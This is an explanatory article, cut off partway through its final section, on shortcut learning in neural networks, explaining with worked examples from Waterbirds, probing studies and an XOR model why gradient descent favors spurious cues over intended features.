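# Why gradient descent favors context-specific heuristics over available abstract representations

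## What it means for a model to hold a representation it does not use

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a neural network to get the right answers by using a feature that merely accompanies them in the training data, instead of the feature its designers intended. In the usual example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network that sorts photographs by animal can score well by responding to the grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reported that recognition software labeled cows correctly on an Alpine pasture, but for a cow on a beach it returned labels such as "Water", "Beach" and "Seashore", and no animal.

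Software that relies on the background to identify cows has often still learned something about the cows themselves. Researchers can sometimes find activity inside the network that tracks the animal quite well. In other cases, they can show that the same network easily learns to recognize the animal once the background gives no help. Either way, a more general solution was available, but training produced a narrower one.

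### How a network learns

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (often one that replaces negative values with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

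Training usually starts from random parameters. A loss function condenses the network's errors on the training examples into a single number. For classification the standard choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. A gradient step moves all the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

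θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Training repeats this update thousands or millions of times.

Two properties of gradient descent matter for shortcuts. First, each step depends only on the slopes at the current parameters, so a large coordinated change that would greatly reduce the loss has no influence on the step unless small changes in that direction also reduce it. Second, the gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident in the correct answers. If the network gives the correct answer probability p, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that answer's score is p − 1, which is close to zero when p is close to one. A network that already gets its training examples right with confidence therefore receives little gradient toward a different rule, even if its current rule is a shortcut.

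A feature is a property of the input that a model can respond to, such as the species of a bird or the language of a text. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that encodes a feature, and the readout is the later part of the network, often just the last layer, that turns representations into outputs. A model can hold a representation that its readout does not use. Suppose the activity before the last layer consists of two numbers, g for the amount of grass and c for the presence of a cow, and the readout computes the score for "cow" as 5g + 0c. Anyone who inspects the activity can read c exactly, but changing c does not change the score.

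### Decodable, used and learnable

People who say that a network "represents" or "knows" a feature tend to conflate three claims. A feature is decodable if an observer can recover it from the network's activity, used if the network's output depends on it, and learnable if the same network would have come to use it under different training.

The standard test of decodability is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) names work by Alain and Bengio as the influential early example. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on labeled inputs, records the activity at some layer and fits a weighted sum of that activity to the feature. High accuracy on fresh inputs means that the activity carries the feature in an easily recoverable form. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*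 that the probe is trained separately from the network and that its result is obtained without reference to the network's own task. The probe can therefore show that the activity correlates with the feature, but not that the network uses the feature to make its predictions.

A probe can recover information that a network does not use, even if the network is untrained. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of a large letter built out of small copies of another letter. From the last convolutional layer of an image network with random parameters, their probe identified either letter more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense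 could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8 percent accuracy, against 82.9 percent for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started from. In a companion experiment with random word vectors, accuracy fell to about 61 percent, still above the 50 percent expected by chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing, which later computation may never access.

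Probes can mislead in other ways too. A flexible probe can memorize its training labels, so its success may reflect the probe more than the network. A linear probe can fail on a feature the network does encode, if no weighted sum of activations recovers it. A probe can also rely on a shortcut. If cows and grass always appear together in its data, a successful "cow" probe may be detecting grass. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, a 2026 paper on robot control models, therefore distinguishes "weak" from "strong" decodability. Decodability is strong only if the same probe still works, without retraining, on deliberately altered inputs.

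Testing whether a network uses a feature requires changing the network's activity and observing the effect on its output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarizes a method by Elazar and colleagues, who located the direction in which a probe reads a feature, removed it from a language model's activity, and measured how much the model's performance changed. Removing some features that probes read very well had little effect on performance.

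Another method, activation patching, copies activity from one run of a network into another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to an image network that counts simple shapes on a grid and keeps a separate vector of activity for each patch of the image. They copied the vector for one object from a run on a two-object image into a run on a one-object image, then let the second run finish. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from an object's vector with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying the vector did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying the vector changed the answer from one to two. Probe accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how much a piece of activity affects the answer. The pattern held over 20 pairs of images, although all of them were tested on a single trained network.

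In a language model the contrast is less stark. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the activity of Google's Gemma-2-9B. They split the activity into thousands of components and deleted small groups of them while the model, instructed to answer wrongly, labeled statements true or false. Deleting components that both the probe and the model's output were sensitive to flipped up to 27 percent of the answers. Deleting the same number of components that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 percent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 percent. Over five repetitions, the gap between the shared and probe-only components narrowed to 10.5 percent against 5.9. The probe evidently picked up something relevant to the answers, since deleting its own components flipped several times more of them than deleting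 random ones, but it was a poor guide to which parts of the activity drove the answers.

Testing whether a network can learn a feature requires training it again without the competing feature, which is a different experiment. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), the best-known case, joined two images into one. Every example of one class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and every example of the other paired a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. The networks reached 100 percent accuracy using the digit alone, and swapping the photograph did not change their output. But when one of the same network designs was trained on only the photographs, it told cars from trucks 95.4 percent of the time. It could therefore learn to use the photographs, although it would have made slightly more mistakes on new images than a network that used the digits.

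*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the strongest components of weights trained on the same joined images and finds that networks do generally learn features of the photographs. If a network's output never responds to a feature, that is therefore weak evidence that training did not encode it in the weights.

### Predictivity, availability and shortcuts

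Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties that could make a network rely on a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data. If grass alone gives the right label for 95 of every 100 training photographs, its predictivity is 0.95. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature, regardless of how predictive it is. Grass can be more available than a cow because it fills much of the picture and looks similar throughout, while the cow may be small, half hidden or facing away. In their experiments, networks could rely on a less predictive feature if it was available enough.

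A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not everywhere the model will be used. The intended feature is the one the designers want behavior to depend on. Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on where the model will be used and what people want from it, and the network has no access to either. For example, relying on grass to recognize cows would work well if the model were only ever used in pastures. Simplicity bias, by contrast, is a property of the learner. Trained networks tend to rely on simple functions of the input when more complex ones fit equally well. This leads to a shortcut only when the simple function is the wrong one. A shortcut often takes the form of a context-specific heuristic, a learned rule that works only for inputs resembling part of the training data.

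In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the idea of shortcut learning as a single problem, uniting failures that the field had discussed under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. They also saw a precedent in animal psychology, where rats that seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by color were actually smelling the paint.

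### Two features that agree, then conflict

Ordinary testing cannot expose a shortcut, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images. For example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions varied freely, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape.

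Most experiments on the subject train a network on data in which two features always agree, then test it on cases where they conflict. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) defines this setup precisely. Suppose each image has a color i and a shape j, each with L possible values. The training set contains only images with i = j, and the label is the shared value. For example, every red object might be a triangle and every blue one a square. The test set contains all combinations of color and shape. When the network labels a blue triangle, its answer shows whether it relies on color or shape. A network that uses only color will match the color label every time and the shape label only 1/L of the time.

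When color, shape, size and orientation all indicated the same one of three labels, the networks relied on color far more than on the other features. Two of the three network designs tested scored near 100 percent on color and about 33 percent, or chance level, on each of the others, as expected of a network that uses only color. The third, a convolutional design, also made some use of size, shape and orientation. The order of preference stayed much the same across ten random starting points.

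When the intended feature and the shortcut agree on every training example, it is hard to call the network's choice between them a mistake. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) stress in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the task is then unsolvable from the data alone, since nothing in the data indicates whether the label means color or shape. Many experiments therefore add disambiguating training examples, on which the two features call for different answers. If a network still follows the shortcut, the failure is more revealing because the training data contained evidence against it.

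### Why the loss does not settle the matter

The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two rules that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, even if they differ on other inputs. In the language of Scimeca and colleagues, the parameter settings that classify by color and those that classify by shape are non-overlapping subsets of the settings that fit the training data. Something other than fit must determine which rule the network learns, and there are four main candidates.

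One reason a model may not use a representation it holds is the course its training took. Hermann and Lampinen found that when two features both predicted the label perfectly, networks favored the one that had been easier to decode before training, preferring color over shape and shape over texture. The other feature sometimes became harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network. Because the gradient shrinks as predictions improve, a feature with a head start may use up most of the learning signal before the other becomes useful.

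The architecture can also determine whether a network can learn a shortcut. The network that sorted stars and moons by position was fully connected, with separate parameters for every location. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have learned that shortcut.

Representations can also differ in scale. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to compute, through separate outputs, the value of a single input bit (the easy feature) and whether the sum of four other bits was odd (the hard feature). The network learned both perfectly. But the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the activity just before the output, and teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing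 it. A new readout built on that activity would start with a strong signal for the easy feature and a weak one for the hard feature. Some combinations of architecture, training method and task weakened or reversed this bias.

Finally, training may favor one solution over another because it is simpler or needs smaller parameters. Scimeca and colleagues found that solutions based on the favored features take up a much larger volume of parameter space and sit in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters barely raise it. They attribute this to simplicity, because a simple function corresponds to many more parameter settings than a complex one. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the parameters at every training step, also discourages rules that need large parameters.

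Experiments on images rarely separate these explanations. Color is easy to decode at the start of training and simple to compute, so an explanation based on the path of training and one based on the resources each rule requires both predict that the model will use color. Their predictions differ when the general rule is slow to learn but takes few resources to maintain, or when the narrow rule needs a new piece for every context.

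None of the four always works against generality. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that simplicity bias is also credited with making large networks generalize at all, since most parameter settings that could fit a training set would be useless on new data. Sometimes the general rule is the simple one, and training finds it. Some language models even extend a behavior well beyond the narrow data they learned it from. We therefore need to explain when training favors the general solution and when it favors the narrow one.

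## Bird photographs and an output layer that reads the background

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs that researchers use to study how image classifiers rely on backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting birds from one photograph collection onto scenery from another. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), waterbirds are seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, pelicans and mallards, and landbirds are all other species. The backgrounds are either water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests).

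In the training set, about 95 percent of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on both. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give the size of each group:

| Bird | Background | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
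| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

A network that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly. The other 240, which show waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, distinguish reliance on the background from reliance on the bird. Apart from some labeling errors, the bird determines the label in every image, so this intended feature is more predictive than the background shortcut.

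Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, until it labeled every training image correctly. On new images with the same group proportions as the training set, its accuracy was 97.3 percent, but on the worst of the four groups it was only 60.0 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. When they stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8 percent, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7 percent. A classifier that used only the background would average about 95 percent and get zero on the worst group, so the network seems to have relied almost completely on the background early in training.

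### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found evidence that the network had a representation of the bird that its output layer underused.

They first tested trained networks on images of birds against a plain grey background. A ResNet-50 trained on the usual mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 percent on ordinary test images and 93.7 percent on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey did little better, at 95.5 percent. Even a network trained without any disambiguating examples went from 38.4 percent to 94 percent. These networks could recognize the birds when the background did not interfere.

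After ordinary training, they replaced the network's last layer and froze the rest. They trained the new layer on held-out images, with equal numbers from all four groups. The smallest group in the held-out set has 133 images, so a balanced sample contains only 532. They fitted the layer to ten such samples, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, compared with 91.4 percent for a leading method that trains the whole network with the background of every training image labeled. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent, because the background does help on most images in that mix.

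The new layer could only compute weighted sums of the frozen layers' outputs, so those layers must already have represented the birds in a form that a weighted sum could separate. The old output layer must have given that information too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for an image were close to the sum of its scores for the background alone and for the bird alone. When the background and the bird favor different classes, the larger contribution determines the answer.

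The same procedure raised worst-group accuracy on other tasks. For recognizing blond hair, where few of the blond people in the training photographs were men, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9 to 88.3 percent. For detecting toxic comments, where mentions of certain social groups were correlated with the toxic label, it rose from 55.6 to 70.1 percent.

In other experiments, the output layer accounted for only part of the problem. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs classified by shape 21.4 percent of the time. Retraining only the output layer on images stripped of their usual texture raised this to 34.0 percent, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4 percent. On the joined images of digits and vehicles, a retrained output layer could not recover the vehicle well if the digit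 had agreed with the label in every training example, but it could if the digit and label had conflicted in as little as 1 percent of the examples.

### When there is a bird feature to recover

The networks of Kirichenko and colleagues had been trained on ImageNet before they were trained on Waterbirds. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a network from scratch, and retraining its last layer raised accuracy on the mismatched Waterbirds images only from 67.4 to 73.3 percent. The best of the other methods they tried, which trained the whole network with background labels, reached 76.7 percent. Much of the bird representation in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from ImageNet, and a few thousand Waterbirds images were not enough to build an equally good one. Prior training is not always necessary, though. On a dataset of cars with misleading surroundings,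 retraining the last layer of a network trained from scratch raised accuracy on the mismatched images from 73.0 to 87.1 percent.

Chew and Wang also found that the bird and the background can be hard for the readout to separate. A convolutional network produces a map of activity for each of its filters, and many designs average each map into a single number before the last layer. On images that join a digit to a photograph, the same filter often responded to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another. Averaging merged the two responses, so the new readout could not keep one and discard the other.

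The researchers measured how much the network's output depended on each half of the image by replacing one half at a time and recording how much the output changed. The photograph, which was the intended feature, accounted for 69.9 percent of the combined effect after ordinary training and 81.6 percent after retraining the last layer. When they also replaced the averaging with a trained weighting of positions, its share rose to 95.2 percent, about the same as in a network trained on data where the digit did not predict the label.

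Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of mismatched to matched examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set used for retraining. Retraining the output layer brought substantial gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. An output layer retrained on the original mixture tends to rely on the background again. Earlier studies had reported gains even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set, which suggested that retraining was beneficial in itself.

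Balancing the groups may not be enough if the images within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that last-layer retraining performed substantially worse under such a change on a dataset of colored digits.

There is still no general theory of when ordinary training will produce both features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls the assumption that it does "highly nontrivial", and in some tasks the intended feature never forms.

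### How a difference in scale becomes a preference

A readout can neglect a perfectly good feature simply because another feature has larger values. Suppose the frozen layers supply two numbers, x₁ for the background and x₂ for the bird. The label y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Both features always equal the label in training, except that the background has scale 3 and the bird has scale 1:

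x₁ = 3y, x₂ = y

The readout computes the score f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "waterbird" if f is positive. The margin, m = yf, measures how strongly the score favors the correct answer. Here it equals 3w₁ + w₂. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + exp(−m)). Differentiating it gives the gradient step:

w₁ increases by 3ηr, w₂ increases by ηr, where r = 1/(1 + exp(m))

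As before, η is the step size. The error term r is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. It multiplies both updates equally, so w₁ always grows three times as fast as w₂ and, if both start at zero, stays three times as large. Each weight multiplies its own feature, so the two contributions to the score are in the ratio 3 × 3 to 1 × 1, or 9 to 1. A larger feature contributes more both because its weight grows faster and because it multiplies that weight.

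| Margin | Error term | Contribution of background | Contribution of bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 9 | 1 |

When the training margin reaches 5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. A waterbird on land has features −3 and 1, so its score is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the model classifies it as a landbird with 98 percent confidence. A probe could still use x₂ to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds without error.

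Further training does not correct the imbalance, because every step pushes the weights in the same 3-to-1 direction and the steps soon become tiny. At a margin of 5, the error term is about 75 times smaller than at the start. With very small steps, the margin takes roughly 140 times as long to grow from 5 to 10 as it took to grow from 0 to 5. The shrinking gradient leaves almost no signal that could correct the imbalance, though it is not the cause.

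Balanced data removes the preference. If training starts from zero and the background agrees with the label in half of the examples, the updates to w₁ cancel exactly and only w₂ grows. Making the scales equal would also help, since the two contributions would then be the same size. Whitening, a transformation that gives all directions of a representation the same variance, does something similar, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that it makes linear probes more robust to spurious correlations.

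Waterbirds lies between these two cases, because the background agrees with the label about 95 percent of the time. At that rate, the first update to the shortcut's weight, w₁, shrinks from 3 to 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7, which is still larger than the update of 1 to w₂. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model of network training. The part of the output driven by the shortcut grows faster at first if the shortcut's strength, discounted for the examples on which it fails, exceeds the strength of the intended feature.

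The disambiguating examples should eventually correct this. At weights of 1.5 and 0.5, such an example has a margin of −4 and an error term of 0.98, about 150 times that of an ordinary example. Even at 5 percent of the data, these examples would dominate the gradient and shift the two-number model until its output depended on the bird when bird and background conflict. But Sagawa and colleagues' network labeled all 240 disambiguating examples correctly in training and still failed on many new ones.

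### Large margins and memorized exceptions

The network can fit the photographs in which bird and background point to different labels by memorizing accidental details of each one, without relying more on the bird. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* how this happens even when the intended feature alone determines every label.

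In their experiment, each input contained the intended feature, which was the label itself; a shortcut feature of scale 10, which agreed with the label 90 percent of the time; and 298 random numbers. They trained a weighted sum of these features on 1,000 examples with the logistic loss. The model labeled every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40 percent on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time. Its accuracy was still below 50 percent after 50,000 passes through the training data, when the training loss was about one billionth, so stalled training does not explain the errors.

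Their explanation uses a known property of gradient descent. If some weighted sum can separate the two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns the weights toward the maximum-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. This need not be the solution that uses the intended feature.

As a rough illustration, suppose there are ten disambiguating examples, a shortcut of scale 10 and 1,000 random numbers per input. Using the intended feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives every ordinary example the same margin with a sum of only 0.01, but leaves the ten disambiguating examples at −1. Each of those ten has its own pattern of random numbers, and weights tuned to these patterns can raise all ten margins to about 1 while adding around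 0.04 to the sum. These weights also disturb the margins of the other examples, and compensating for that adds somewhat more, but the total is still well below 1.

The maximum-margin solution can therefore combine a shortcut with memorized exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that it depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature when the exceptions are few enough, the shortcut's scale is large enough and the inputs contain enough random numbers. The result holds even for some models with fewer weights than training examples. New exceptions have different random numbers, so memorizing the training exceptions does not help the model classify them. This matches the Waterbirds results, where accuracy in the worst group was 100 percent on training images and 60 percent on new ones.

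A model that used only the intended feature would give every example the same margin, while one that uses the shortcut gives larger margins to ordinary examples than to exceptions. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that penalize margins above a threshold. With one of these losses, the same linear model achieved nearly perfect test accuracy. The losses also reduced shortcut use in networks trained on images and text.

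Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the preference for large margins is not the only cause. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the network's output on another. The kernel divides what a network learns into components that the network learns at different speeds. They analyze linear networks trained on data in bell-shaped clusters, with most of the data in clusters that contain the shortcut. The networks learn the components aligned with these large clusters faster, and those components keep a larger weight after training.

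When the cluster centers lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on cluster k has size

π_k‖μ_k‖ / (s + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its center from zero and s is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with centers at distance 1 that hold 90 and 10 percent of the data. If s is 0.5, their weights are about 0.64 and 0.17. If s is 0.01, they are about 0.99 and 0.91. The larger cluster has a clear advantage only when examples within a cluster differ substantially.

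This formula applies to the squared-error loss, which is lowest when outputs are exactly +1 or −1, so larger margins don't reduce it. Lim and colleagues then prove that as a penalty on large outputs, added to cross-entropy, grows ever stronger, the relative weights of the components approach those under squared error. The preference for the shortcut can thus persist when the margin is controlled.

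The two theories disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about the intended feature. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, the intended feature equals the label exactly, so a model can give every example the same margin by using that feature alone. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, every feature is noisy, and no linear model can make all the margins equal. The best compromise then depends on which examples are most common. Bird photographs are surely closer to the noisy case, but Lim and colleagues' proofs cover only linear networks and shortcuts that dominate because of their share of the data.

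Some evidence also suggests that trained last layers do not get close to the maximum-margin solution in practice. Hill and colleagues trained new last layers for ten times the usual number of steps and found that they had not converged to it. On Waterbirds, the smallest margin in a group was only weakly correlated with accuracy on that group, with coefficients between 0.27 and 0.29. Although these measurements concern retrained last layers rather than the original training of the whole network, they suggest that the early course of training may matter more than its theoretical endpoint. In the two-number model, the 9-to-1 split appears at the first step, and it would be the same under squared error.

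### Why simple features tend to have larger scale

The derivation assumed that the shortcut had the larger scale. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues suggest why this is often so. An easy feature took up more of a network's activity than a hard one, even though the network had learned both equally well. The two features were statistically independent, so neither could help predict the other's label, and they did not compete as the features in Waterbirds do.

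The researchers predicted the activity before the output from the value of one feature at a time and calculated the share of the activity's variance that each feature explained. A feature with a larger share has a larger scale in the sense used in the derivation. The network mastered the easy feature almost at once, but the variance due to that feature kept growing long afterward, most quickly while the network was learning the hard feature.

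Learning order explains only part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when the hard feature was learned first. Complexity also contributes. There is essentially one way to represent the value of a single input, but a network can compute whether four inputs have an odd sum from many different intermediate patterns. The activity for the hard feature may therefore include several patterns that do not line up with the final answer.

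Lampinen and colleagues tested this by counting all activity that depended on the four relevant inputs, in whatever form. A large gap remained when the network learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first, and in some cases it reversed slightly. Features present in 10 percent of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them.

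The difference in scale affected what new classifiers learned. The researchers trained classifiers on the activity of these networks to predict a new label, which the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when both were weakly predictive, but increasingly on the easy one as both became more predictive. Since the network had already computed both features and they were equally predictive, the preference must have come from how it represented them. The classifiers were new readouts on frozen layers, and their preference matched the two-number model's prediction for that case.

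The pattern has exceptions. When trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and the Adam optimizer, some networks represented the hard feature slightly more strongly by the end of training. Residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, learned color first but represented shape much more strongly when each image contained one object. When images contained several objects and each feature had only two possible answers, they again represented color more strongly. The Waterbirds experiments also used residual networks, so a larger scale for the background could plausibly explain their behavior, but it needs to be measured in the trained network itself.

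## A logic task in which a simple clue holds back the rule

The networks that did best on Waterbirds probably learned much of their bird representation from ImageNet, so those experiments show little about why a network favors one feature over another while it is still learning both. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), LaBonte and Muthukumar studied an artificial task in which the network learns both features from scratch and the first gradient steps are easy to calculate.

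Each example is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label y is the exclusive-or of the first two numbers. It is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same, so y = −x₁x₂. This rule is the intended feature, and it is always right. The third number, x₃, is a clue that equals the label with probability 1 − λ, so λ is the share of disambiguating examples. The other numbers are random noise. At λ = 0.1, the examples divide as follows:

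| x₁ | x₂ | Label | Share with clue +1 | Share with clue −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 2.5% | 22.5% |

A network that follows the clue is right 90 percent of the time. Each training step uses new random examples, so the network cannot memorize the exceptions the way the bird classifiers could.

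### Why the first gradient favors the clue

The correlation between an input and the label is the average of their product. For the clue, the product is +1 with probability 1 − λ and −1 with probability λ, so the correlation is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 at λ = 0.1. For x₁ and x₂ the correlation is zero, because each is +1 in half of the examples with either label. These two inputs carry information about the label only through their product.

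Suppose a model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, with all three weights starting at zero. It initially gives both labels a probability of 0.5, so every example has an error term of 0.5. The first gradient step increases each weight by η/2 times the correlation between its input and the label. At λ = 0.1, w₃ grows by 0.4η while w₁ and w₂ stay at zero. They remain at zero in later steps because x₁ and x₂ are each uninformative about the label, even given the clue x₃.

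A network with a hidden layer between the inputs and the output can learn the rule. Four units in that layer are enough, each with its own output weight:

f = ½ [max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂)]

The first two units are active when the inputs differ, and the last two when they are the same.

However, the push toward this solution is weak when training starts from small random weights. A unit with a positive output weight a, for example, should learn to respond to x₁ − x₂. Examples with inputs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) both have the label +1, so they push the unit's weights equally hard in opposite directions. If the unit is active on both kinds of example, the pushes cancel. A net push remains only when x₁ and x₂ themselves determine whether the unit is active, which requires the rest of its weighted sum to be close to zero.

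LaBonte and Muthukumar derive both pushes for this early stage:

push on the clue weight ≈ ηa(½ − λ)

push on the rule weights ≈ η(√2/4)|a|P

P is the probability that the rest of the sum is small enough for the two rule inputs to determine the result. For a unit with typical starting weights and 100 inputs, P is about 0.11. At λ = 0.1, the update to the rule weights is about 0.04η|a|, compared with 0.4η|a| for the clue. With 10,000 inputs, P falls to about 0.011, and the clue's advantage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold.

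### Alignment, growth and suppression

The clue's advantage develops in three phases. In the first, which is very short, a unit's clue weight may have the wrong sign, so the unit contributes to the wrong answer. The gradient pushes the clue weight toward the sign of the unit's output weight. Since the clue weight starts much smaller than the output weight, it changes sign before the output weight can.

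Next, the clue weight grows exponentially, because the clue weight and the output weight each make the other grow faster as they get larger. The rule weights can also grow this way, and nothing suppresses them yet. But their initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, and the phase is too short for them to catch up. By the end of the phase, the network follows the clue on nearly all inputs.

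Suppression begins in the third phase, which takes up most of the training. Let q be the probability that the network gives to the clue's answer. On an ordinary example this answer is right, so the error term is 1 − q. On an exception it is wrong, and the error term is q. Ordinary examples push the clue weight up and exceptions push it down, so the net push is proportional to

(1 − λ)(1 − q) − λq = 1 − λ − q

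Both kinds of example support the rule, so their error terms add up to (1 − λ)(1 − q) + λq, which is 0.5 at the start. If one example in a thousand is an exception and q has reached 0.99, the total is about 0.011, roughly 45 times smaller than at the start. This is the fading gradient again, caused here by large margins on the ordinary examples.

A large clue weight holds back the rule in a second way. Once the clue dominates a unit's weighted sum, the rule inputs rarely affect whether the unit is active, and their pushes cancel almost completely.

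### What the theorem establishes

The main theorem assumes small steps, small starting weights, a wide enough network and large enough batches. It also assumes that the clue is nearly perfect, meaning that the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log d, where d is the number of inputs. Under these conditions, as d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples where the clue agrees with the rule and zero on examples where they conflict.

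The network is in this state after roughly as much training as it would need to learn the exclusive-or without a clue. The theorem does not cover what happens later. It applies to networks with one hidden layer and tasks with one clue and one rule, but not to tasks where the share of exceptions stays fixed, say at 10 percent, as the number of inputs grows. Only the analysis of the third phase assumes a nearly perfect clue. The first two phases are the same when exceptions are common.

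### When exceptions are more common

With a fixed share λ of exceptions, the clue weight stops growing when the network's confidence in the clue, q, reaches the clue's reliability, 1 − λ, because the net push on the weight is then zero. The error terms still add up to 2λ(1 − λ), so the rule continues to receive some gradient.

LaBonte and Muthukumar worked out the consequences for a single idealized unit. The clue settles at a margin of log((1 − λ)/λ), and the rule weights grow exponentially at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) times that margin. If the rule weights start at a strength of 0.001, their formula gives these crossing times, where one unit of time is 1/η steps:

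| Share of exceptions | Margin from the clue | Growth rate of the rule | Time until the rule overtakes the clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 571 |

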